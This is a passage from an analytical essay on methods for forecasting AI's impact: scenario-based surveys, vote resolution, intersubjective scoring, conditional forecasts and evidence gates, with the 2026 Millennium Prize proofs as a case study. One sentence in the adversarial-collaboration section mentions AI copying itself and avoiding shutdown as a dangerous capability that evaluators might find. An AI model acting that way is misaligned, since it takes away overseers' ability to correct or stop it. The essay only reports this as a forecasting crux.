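Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow-progress scenario, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI can produce a song that listeners would rate as highly as one from a major record label. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. Calling this "slow" progress could lead panelists to expect more progress than they would have predicted unprompted.

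In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard compared the slow scenario with other forecasts. Metaculus users expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism thought general-purpose humanoid robots were about a decade away. The comparison is a little unfair, because the robots in the scenario can be slower than people and can need a predictable home and occasional help.

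The report's author pointed to the best-match rule, under which any world slower than the slow scenario still counts as "slow". The question was never meant to cover extreme possibilities, and other LEAP questions, including the TRS, cover a wider range. FRI had tried a version that also described current capabilities, but longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true.

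The best-match rule doesn't address the possible anchoring, though. FRI could measure it by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, "little change since 2025", and comparing the two halves' answers. The opposite complaints are also a bad sign for the vote, because if experts can't agree on whether a scenario describes 2025, their votes in 2030 will partly reflect how they read the descriptions.

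### Voting on the outcome

FRI could resolve the TRS question by a vote too. Suppose it asks a panel at the end of 2040 which level AI has reached. Some voters will misread the scale, so 60% choose the right level and 20% choose each of its neighbours. (If the right level is 5 or 10, 80% choose it and 20% choose the one neighbour.) A forecaster who believes the example distribution should expect these shares of the vote:

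| Level | Belief | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 8% | 9.2% |
| 7 | 20% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 35% | 29.8% |
| 9 | 24% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 13.6% |

If FRI scored forecasts against the vote shares, she would have to report the last column, with almost a quarter more on level 10 than she believes. If FRI declared the median vote to be the outcome, she could report her beliefs, because the median voter chooses the right level in every case. A surveyor who plans a vote should therefore commit to declaring a single winning level and ask forecasters how likely each level is to win.

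Taking the median reduces error only if some voters choose too high a level and others too low. By 2040, AI may seem as ordinary as electricity does now, and most voters might choose too low a level. A forecaster would then have to predict the bias as well as the impact. The voters themselves may also change. LEAP's panel is about 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists, and FRI promises to recruit the same mix if the panel's composition changes significantly by 2030. But the computer scientists who still answer surveys after five years may not be typical of those who joined.

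Panelists who vote are also judging their own forecasts. Someone who predicted a large share of votes for "rapid" has a reason to vote for it, though one vote in a panel of 339 moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points.

A vote is more reliable when the question is narrower. LEAP also asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. If a solver reports help from AI, five specialists will decide whether it was substantial. A majority must agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and that the solver probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Mathematicians might still disagree, but they would be answering a clearly defined question. The TRS surveyor could similarly specify in advance what evidence each level requires.

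On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, whoever writes a question usually also decides the answer, though moderators can step in if the author disappears or makes an obvious mistake. This is quick and takes little work, and bettors can ask the author about unclear cases beforehand. It works well for questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way. On a TRS question, however, people would be betting on one person's reading of the scale. A single judge who chooses the right level 60% of the time would resolve 40% of questions wrongly, whereas the median of 57 such judges with independent errors would almost always be right. A moderator can overrule an author who ignores the stated criteria, but is no better placed than the author to tell an 8 from a 9.

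### Scoring forecasters against one another

A surveyor who wants to reward good forecasts now, without waiting for a vote in 2040, can use *intersubjective scoring*, which compares a person's answer with other people's answers and so doesn't need an outcome. Several methods do this, and all of them use the fact that a person's own opinion tells her something about what others think.

Suppose LEAP asks each panelist whether AI is more likely to reach level 9 or higher by 2040 ("high") or to stay at level 8 or lower ("low"). Everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of the panel lean towards "high", and initially considers the two cases equally likely. A panelist who leans towards "high" treats her own opinion as evidence for the 60% case, because that opinion is three times as likely in the 60% case as in the 20% case. She therefore gives the 60% case a 75% chance and expects 50% of the panel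 to answer "high". A panelist who leans towards "low" gives the 60% case a one-in-three chance and expects only 33% of the panel to answer "high".

The psychologist Dražen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts the share of people who will give each answer. The answer then earns

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, the kind that the logarithmic pool uses. The prediction earns a separate score for accuracy. An answer therefore gains points if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gives it.

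| | 60% lean towards "high" | 20% lean towards "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answering "high" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for answering "low" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

A panelist who leans towards "high" has an expected score of 0.11 if she says so and −0.19 if she says "low". One who leans towards "low" has an expected score of 0.05 if she answers honestly and −0.28 if she doesn't. Prelec's proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions, differ only in what they have learned, and expect everyone else to be honest. In the example, each panelist answers only "high" or "low", but FRI could use the method to ask which of the six levels is most likely.

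*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks each panelist only for an answer. The surveyor turns it into a forecast of what another, randomly chosen panelist will answer, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, an answer of "high" becomes a forecast that the other panelist has a 50% chance of answering "high", and an answer of "low" becomes a forecast of 33%. Honest panelists hold these same probabilities, so lying would commit them to a forecast they consider wrong. The surveyor has to know beforehand how common each opinion might be, and nobody knows that for the impact of AI.

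In *choice matching*, published by Prelec and three co-authors in 2019, people again give an answer and predict everyone else's. Each person's reward depends partly on the accuracy of her own prediction and partly on the average accuracy of those who gave the same answer. A panelist who leans towards "high" thinks a prediction of 50% is about right. She expects others who lean the same way to predict 50% as well, so she wants to join their group by answering "high". The method depends on people with the same opinion making similar predictions, and people with different opinions making different ones.

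Karger and three colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* in 2021. The organisers divide the forecasters into two groups and score each person by how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she thinks the other group is also looking for the right answer and sees no reason to expect its median to be too high or too low, her best estimate of the truth is also her best estimate of that median. Forecasters can give whole probabilities, which makes this method the easiest to use for the TRS.

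*Self-resolving prediction markets*, a 2023 paper by Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen, proposes a market in which people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. The market has some chance of closing after each forecast. The organisers then score everybody except the last few people against the final forecast, which is the best available substitute for the outcome because the last person has seen the most information. The last few people receive a fixed payment, so they have no reason to lie but also no reason to try hard.

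### Do these methods reward guessing the consensus?

Panelists may try to predict each other's answers instead of the impact of AI. In the peer prediction example, an honest panelist can expect a Brier score of 0.50 if she leans towards "high" and 0.44 if she leans towards "low" (lower is better). If all the panelists answer "low" regardless of what they believe, each of them scores 0.22. Once everyone else is doing this, nobody can improve their score by being honest, and the survey contains no information.

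People do find such strategies. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had online participants play a repeated game with peer prediction payments. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. In a version without these payments, most players told the truth throughout. LEAP's experts can't watch each other's answers round by round, so they would find it harder to coordinate. Still, the experiment suggests that a badly chosen incentive can lead to less honest answers than no incentive.

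The Bayesian truth serum has done better where people have a reason to hide something. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their research practices. Some were told that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by Prelec's method. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group. But unlike people forecasting what level AI will reach, the psychologists already knew the true answer to the question they were asked.

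Karger and his colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. People scored against another group's forecasts were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. The researchers then had two groups estimate how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, which no outcome can settle because a country can't both adopt a policy and go without it. The two groups gave similar estimates. This suggests the method is consistent, but two groups that read the same studies could also agree on a wrong answer.

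Reciprocal scoring can reward a dissenter for hiding her view, even when the other forecasters are honest. Suppose a panelist gives level 10 a 40% chance but expects the other group's median to be 11%. She can expect the best score if she reports 11% and keeps her reasons to herself. Yet her own forecast matters most if she is right, and outlying forecasts about AI sometimes are. In 2021, a group of paid forecasters predicted that the best AI system would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, by the end of June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%. Someone who had forecast 50% would have come near the bottom of a ranking based on the group's median.

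The choice of reference group can matter just as much. FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risks used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, so to score well, a forecaster needed to know which group to match.

But a single outcome is also an unreliable basis for scoring. Suppose the true chance of level 10 is 11%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 40%. If they are scored on the outcome, the worse forecaster wins in 11% of cases. If they are scored against a reference group's median, the better forecaster wins every time, provided the median is below 25%. In 2017 Jens Witkowski and other researchers tested scores based on the crowd's forecast with data from a large geopolitical tournament, and found them competitive with ordinary outcome-based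 scores when the number of questions was small. However, crowds had a good record on those questions, and they don't yet have one on the impact of AI by 2040.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to reciprocal scoring, where one number serves as both a belief and a guess about other people. Asking for the two separately removes much of the problem and can reveal when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed this in 2017 with questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than people predict, and choosing the answer that was more common than predicted gave fewer errors than choosing the most popular one. This method works when the minority knows something the majority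 doesn't and is aware of being in the minority.

For the TRS question, FRI could keep asking for each panelist's own distribution without paying for it, since most people seem to answer honestly when they have no reason to lie. It could then ask panelists to predict the panel's average distribution and reward accurate predictions, which it can check within days. Suppose experts give level 10 an average probability of 11% but predict an average of 6%. They would then be underestimating how likely their peers think level 10 is. This might mean that many of them have seen evidence they assume others have missed, or only that few of them discuss such an extreme outcome in public. FRI could look in their written explanations for signs of which is true.

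## What do forecasts that depend on a condition tell us?

A minister may care more about how likely level 10 would be if AI progressed rapidly over the next few years than about how likely it is overall. A *conditional forecast* answers this kind of question by giving a probability on the assumption that a condition occurs. The surveyor scores the forecast only if the condition does occur. Otherwise the surveyor annuls it, and it doesn't affect the forecaster's score.

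Annulling a forecast when its condition isn't met matters because an "if" sentence can count as true just because the condition is false. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and thinks it would make level 9 or higher 60% likely. The panelist's probability that either progress isn't rapid or AI reaches level 9 or higher is then 86% + 14% × 60%, or about 94%. If the surveyor scored that either-or claim instead of the 60% forecast, panelists could do well knowing only that rapid progress is unlikely.

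### What annulment costs

Let c be the probability that the condition occurs. With a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's expected score is

c × (expected score if the condition occurs) + (1 − c) × 0.

Her answer can't change c, so she does best by maximizing the expression in the first bracket. The rule is proper, so she does that by reporting her honest conditional probability.

But the penalty for carelessness is also smaller when c is low. Suppose she would say 60% after an hour's thought but writes 40% in a hurry. If the condition occurs, this worsens her expected Brier score by 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and at £100 per point she loses £8. If the condition has only a 5% chance, her expected loss is 40p, and few people would think for an hour to save 40p. The surveyor could multiply all payments by 20 to compensate, but a forecaster who gave the condition a 1% chance would still have only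 a fifth of the usual incentive.

Forecasters also get little feedback when the conditions are unlikely. If 100 questions each depend on a separate condition with a 5% chance of being met, about five will be scored. If all 100 depend on the same condition, there is a 95% chance that none will be.

Some questions can reward forecasters for only one of the possible answers. On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work. In October 2025, the forecast from 142 people was 2%. If the answer is yes, no one will be alive to receive points, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should enter the lowest number the site accepts.

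### Rebuilding the unconditional forecast

If exactly one of the conditions must occur, we can combine the conditional forecasts into an unconditional one. We multiply each conditional probability by the probability of its condition and add up the results, a rule called the *law of total probability*. The table does this for LEAP's three scenarios of AI capabilities in 2030. The scenario probabilities are averages of economists' forecasts from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), and the conditional probabilities are illustrative.

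| Progress by 2030 | Probability | Level 9 or higher by 2040 | Contribution | Level 10 by 2040 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 20% | 7.7% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 40% | 19.0% | 10% | 4.7% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 60% | 8.4% | 30% | 4.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 35% | | 11% |

The totals match the example distribution. Rapid progress has a probability of only 14% but accounts for almost 40% of the chance of level 10.

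The same arithmetic can expose contradictions. If a panelist gives level 9 or higher a 35% probability overall, but 30%, 55% and 80% under the three scenarios, her conditional forecasts imply 49%. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The description of rapid progress may have made level 9 too easy to imagine, or she may have forgotten about rapid progress when she gave the 35%. A weaker check works without the scenario probabilities, because an unconditional forecast must lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones.

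Karger and colleagues applied both checks to their economic forecasts and invited experts to revise answers that failed. They were lenient about the weighted average. Someone who forecast growth of 2.5% would pass unless her other answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. They were strict about the weaker check and dropped forecasts that still failed it.

The law applies to probabilities and means, but not to medians. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' median forecasts for the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050: 59.2% under slow progress, 57.0% under moderate and 55.0% under rapid. Their average, weighted by the scenario probabilities, is 57.6%, but the economists' median unconditional forecast was 58.3%. This difference doesn't prove that any economist was inconsistent.

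Medians can also hide an extreme scenario. Suppose an economist expects growth of about 2.4%, give or take a point, without rapid progress, and is certain that rapid progress would bring growth of 20%. If she gives rapid progress a 14% chance, her mean forecast is 4.9%, but her median is only 2.6%, close to her forecast without rapid progress.

### The economy under rapid progress

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average. The researchers paid participants for their time and for insightful explanations, not for accuracy. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP.

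| | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5% is surprisingly low for an economy in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The United States grew about as fast after the Second World War. The economists weren't confident in the figure, though, and their median 10th and 90th percentiles for the late 2040s were 1% and 7%.

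People's economic forecasts might differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts into a part between scenarios and a part within them. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. If each is fairly sure of these growth rates, 89% of the variance lies between scenarios, and they disagree mostly about capabilities. In the actual forecasts, the between-scenario share was only 5.2%, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about economic effects.

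This conclusion is weakened by a mismatch in dates: the scenarios describe capabilities in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress by 2030 may disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2050, and the calculation would treat this as a disagreement about economics. The forecasts for 2030 avoid this problem and still support the conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected 3.3% growth if it happened, and the rest expected 3.5%.

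### Catastrophe, crime and democracy

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the scenarios in questions about harm. A catastrophe here means an event in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
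| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the economists' scenario probabilities imply a 3% to 7% overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. A reader who sees only the 10% might mistake it for the overall chance.

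Assuming rapid AI progress, experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two are authoritarian now, and the median expert expected about two in 2040 when FRI asked for a forecast without any condition.

In another question in this wave, the condition was the outcome itself. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Assuming such an event happens, experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

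FRI had earlier asked conditional questions, following its 2022 tournament on existential risks. In a post written with FRI, Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When a follow-up survey asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction rose more than fourfold, to 1%. Among the roughly two dozen AI experts who answered, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

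The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the follow-up question didn't specify AI as the cause of human extinction. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1%. Anyone who read the follow-up question literally could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI changed the risk.

### Which answers would change people's minds?

Conditional forecasts can also show which questions are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters from May 2022 to October 2023 about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such events that gives the forecaster's new probability of extinction after each one. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria,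 and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

The *value of information* (VOI) of a question is the improvement in the log score on the final question that a forecaster expects from learning the answer. If an answer moves her probability from p to r, the improvement is

D(r, p) = r × ln(r ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r) ÷ (1 − p)).

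VOI is the average of D over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

Take level 10 as the final question, with a probability of 11%, and ask whether progress will be rapid by 2030. A yes has a 14% chance and would raise the probability to 30%. A no must then lower it to 7.9%, because the two results have to average 11%. D is 0.133 for a yes and 0.005 for a no, so

VOI = 0.14 × 0.133 + 0.86 × 0.005 = 0.023.

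Knowing for certain whether AI will reach level 10 would be worth 0.347, so the question about rapid progress provides about 6.7% of the maximum possible value. A question about an event that would raise the probability to 90%, but has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, provides about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events like this.

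The best question from the interviews, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the websites hadn't chosen their questions to shed light on extinction, and the ranking relies on very quick judgments by only eight people. VOI also measures only how much forecasters expect to change their forecasts, and they could be wrong about that or change them in the wrong direction.

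In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used a similar measure in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. FRI brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

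Both groups looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would shift their views. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' views.

The law of total probability helps explain why no crux did much better. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can consistently give at most a 0.6% chance to an event that would raise her estimate to 20%. If she gave the event a 10% chance, her current estimate would have to be at least 2%. People who disagree this much must therefore also disagree about how likely the decisive evidence is, or about what it would mean.

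As in the economic survey, the two groups agreed about AI's capabilities but differed greatly about what would follow. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

### Why a condition isn't a cause

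A catastrophe can be more likely in worlds with rapid AI progress without the progress causing it. Similarly, rain is more likely when a barometer falls, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies will race recklessly to build better AI. If they race, the chance of rapid progress is 24% and the chance of catastrophe is 9%. If they don't, the chances are 4% and 1%. Suppose also that, whether or not they race, the speed of progress has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is still 7.9% given rapid progress and 4.5% otherwise, because rapid progress is evidence of a race. A government that slowed progress without ending the recklessness would therefore not reduce the chance of catastrophe.

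LEAP's cybercrime forecasts contain a clear sign of this problem. Experts expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if progress is rapid by the end of 2030, but the state of AI in 2030 can't affect crime in 2026. The experts presumably assumed that a world heading for rapid progress would already have more capable AI in 2026. That assumption is sensible, but it means that part of the $24 billion difference in 2031 could also reflect whatever else distinguishes such a world. FRI claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk.

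The bias can also go the other way. A major war might slow AI progress and kill a tenth of humanity, so worlds with slow progress include some that are dangerous for other reasons. Forecasts that assume safeguards have a similar problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic under various AI capabilities and protective measures. A forecaster who assumes governments have adopted strict safeguards could lower her estimate because she expects the safeguards to work, or raise it because she infers that governments saw something alarming.

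Surveyors who want a causal estimate should ask for it directly. Karger and colleagues asked how each of six policies would affect growth and employment, compared with adopting none of them. But nobody can score the answers, as was also the case for the Covid-19 policies in the test of reciprocal scoring.

### When the forecast decides the condition

Under annulment, honest forecasting is the best strategy only if the forecaster can't influence the condition. Forecasters can influence it in a *decision market* (a term coined by the economist Robin Hanson), where people forecast what would happen under each option and the organiser uses the forecasts to choose one. The forecasts for the rejected options are then annulled.

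Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two safety policies its adviser considers more likely to succeed. She privately gives policy A a 5% chance and policy B 60%. If she reports this, the government adopts B and she expects a Brier score of 0.48. If she instead reports 5% for A and 4% for B, the government adopts A, which will almost certainly fail as she predicted. She then expects a much better score of 0.095, and her false forecast for B is never tested because B is not adopted.

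Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011. The government gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the choice it made. If it follows the forecasts 95% of the time and picks the other policy 5% of the time, the score in the rarer case is multiplied by 20. On average, each forecast then counts as much as if its policy were always chosen, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice. A random choice also doesn't depend on the state of the world, so the conditional forecast becomes a forecast of what the policy would cause. But the government must sometimes adopt a policy that it expects to fail, and the method doesn't work for conditions that nobody can set at random, such as the speed of AI progress.

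Advisers may also care which decision is made. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is too likely, and a weather forecaster who gets a kickback if the mayor hires a banquet hall instead. Suppose the mayor will hire the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, the forecaster believes the chance is 35%, and the kickback is £50. If each Brier point is worth £100 to her, reporting 41% instead of 35% costs her 72p on average and earns her the £50 kickback.

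Boutilier's solution is to compensate experts for the money they lose by answering honestly. If the mayor pays the forecaster an extra £50 when choosing the park, the forecaster receives £50 either way, and her report affects only her score. The mayor has to know the size of the kickback, but Boutilier shows that even a rough idea of it limits how much the forecaster will misreport. An employee of an AI company who forecasts the effects of a pause in development could stand to lose a fortune in shares, and few governments could afford to compensate her.

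### How accurate are conditional forecasts?

In 2009, Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson showed people brief scenes made up of shapes and asked them to estimate various probabilities. Direct estimates of a conditional probability were closer to the truth than estimates calculated by dividing the probability of both events by the probability of the condition. This is some evidence for asking panelists directly for the probability of level 9 given rapid progress, although judging shapes on a screen is very different from forecasting the 2040s.

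The conditional forecasts in the studies of AI are still mostly untested. Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from then on whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Even then, LEAP's forecasts will be only partly testable, because at most one of the three scenarios will have occurred.

The forecasts that do get scored may also be unrepresentative. If a condition occurs that a panelist considered 5% likely, her forecast of what follows may be worse than usual, because she didn't expect to be in that situation. A surveyor could build a track record sooner by using conditions that have roughly even odds and resolve within months, such as whether a company releases a particular model by December. About half of those forecasts could be scored, instead of one in twenty.

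## What evidence should be required before a level counts as reached?

If judges decide in 2040 which level AI has reached, forecasters must guess how those judges will read the scale. A surveyor can reduce the guesswork by announcing an *evidence gate* for each level beforehand, which is a rule that the level counts as reached only when named evidence has appeared. If the evidence doesn't appear in time, the forecast usually resolves "No", whereas a surveyor would annul a conditional forecast whose condition failed.

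### The parts of a gate

A complete gate has six parts. LEAP's questions include examples of each.

| Part | What it settles | Example from LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | Whose report counts | The research group Epoch AI, for scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems |
| Threshold | What the report must show | Taxi trips in cars that drive themselves at "SAE Level 4" or above |
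| Deadline | By when | 2027, 2030 and 2040, for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem |
| Judge | Who decides unclear points | Five mathematicians, on whether AI's help was substantial |
| Fallback source | Who steps in if the source fails | At least three experts from outside the panel |
| Default | What happens if nothing appears | "No", for the Millennium question |

Sources and thresholds can change before the deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes checking whether the engineering body SAE might redefine Level 4 driving automation before 2030. If that were likely, he would have to forecast how the definition would change as well as how the cars would progress.

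Murphy and colleagues planned for such changes to FrontierMath. If Epoch AI alters the problems, FRI will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores, perhaps because models already get more than 90%, the question goes to the outside experts. Epoch AI did revise the problems in June 2026, and its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original problems. LEAP's question may therefore resolve on the uncorrected problems, while everyone else quotes scores on the corrected ones.

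### Forecasting the report instead of the fact

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of reaching some level by the deadline. If AI reaches it, she sees a 60% chance that the named source will report this in time. If AI doesn't, she sees a 3% chance of a false report. Her forecast should be

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.258, or 25.8%.

The 25.8% is the chance of a report. A reader who takes it for the chance of reaching the level will be 14 percentage points too low. To recover her belief, the reader needs her other two numbers:

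(25.8 − 3) ÷ (60 − 3) = 40%.

Surveys that use gates should therefore ask for all three.

A gate also makes forecasters' answers closer together than their beliefs about the level. With the same reporting chances, someone who thinks AI is 90% likely to reach the level should answer 54.3%, and someone who thinks it is 10% likely should answer 8.7%, so an 80-point disagreement appears as a 46-point one. Even a forecaster who is certain that AI will reach the level should answer only 60%.

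One remedy is to set separate deadlines for the event and the report. If AI must reach the level by the end of 2040 but the source has until the end of 2042 to report it, the chance of a timely report might rise from 60% to 85%. The forecast would then be 35.8%, much closer to the forecaster's belief.

### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. LEAP's question resolves "Yes" only if the Institute credibly reports that someone has solved one. If AI only assisted, the five mathematicians must also approve.

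The Clay Mathematics Institute is a very cautious source. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a respected refereed publication, survive at least two more years of scrutiny, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The Institute may then convene a committee that includes at least two experts on the problem, and may still decide to award nothing. It keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years and refuses all requests to recognise a solution, so FRI can't just ask it whether a problem counts as solved.

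Mayland noticed that, under the two-year rule, a "Yes" for 2027 would have required somebody to publish a solution by the end of 2025, so he gave 2027 a 2% probability, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He found the detail "super satisfying" because it would improve his Brier score, though he learned nothing about AI from it. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and Mayland suspected that the Institute's fine print had lowered both.

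On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that they can break down in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, which faces further scrutiny. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17.

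Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". By December, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof for a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean specialists certified the proof within a day, but that no journal had published a full account people could read. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, adds that OpenAI's proof has been verified less firmly than Alpöge's.

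The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) still refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. The Institute concedes that its rules predate much of today's proof-checking software, but defends the rules' principles and slowness.

LEAP's question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve "No". Even if the Institute accepted OpenAI's write-up of 8 September 2026 as a qualifying publication, the two years would end in September 2028. The Institute could change its rules, or declare the problem solved before deciding on a prize, but nothing in its December statement suggests it will do either. Mayland's 2% forecast will probably score very well, although AI may have solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. Anyone who quoted the 2% as the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2027 would have been badly wrong.

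The answer for 2030 depends mostly on mathematicians and editors. If a journal published the Navier–Stokes proof in mid-2027, the two-year waiting period would end in mid-2029, and the Institute would have about 18 months to decide before the end of 2030. Mayland counts seven years from publication to the award for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem with a recognised solution so far. A similar delay would put the Navier–Stokes award in about 2034, too late for 2030 but well before 2040. The waiting period may also start later than mid-2027, because it begins only when someone publishes a solution. Mint reports that OpenAI won't seek the prize, so the company may be in no hurry to submit its proof to a journal.

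### The same proof at other gates

What counts as solving the Navier–Stokes problem is also open to dispute. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one is enough. OpenAI claims to have proved two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that the company's proof relies on a force designed to cause the breakdown, which disappointed mathematicians who wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed to have proved that it can. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared, nobody outside their team had checked the claim.

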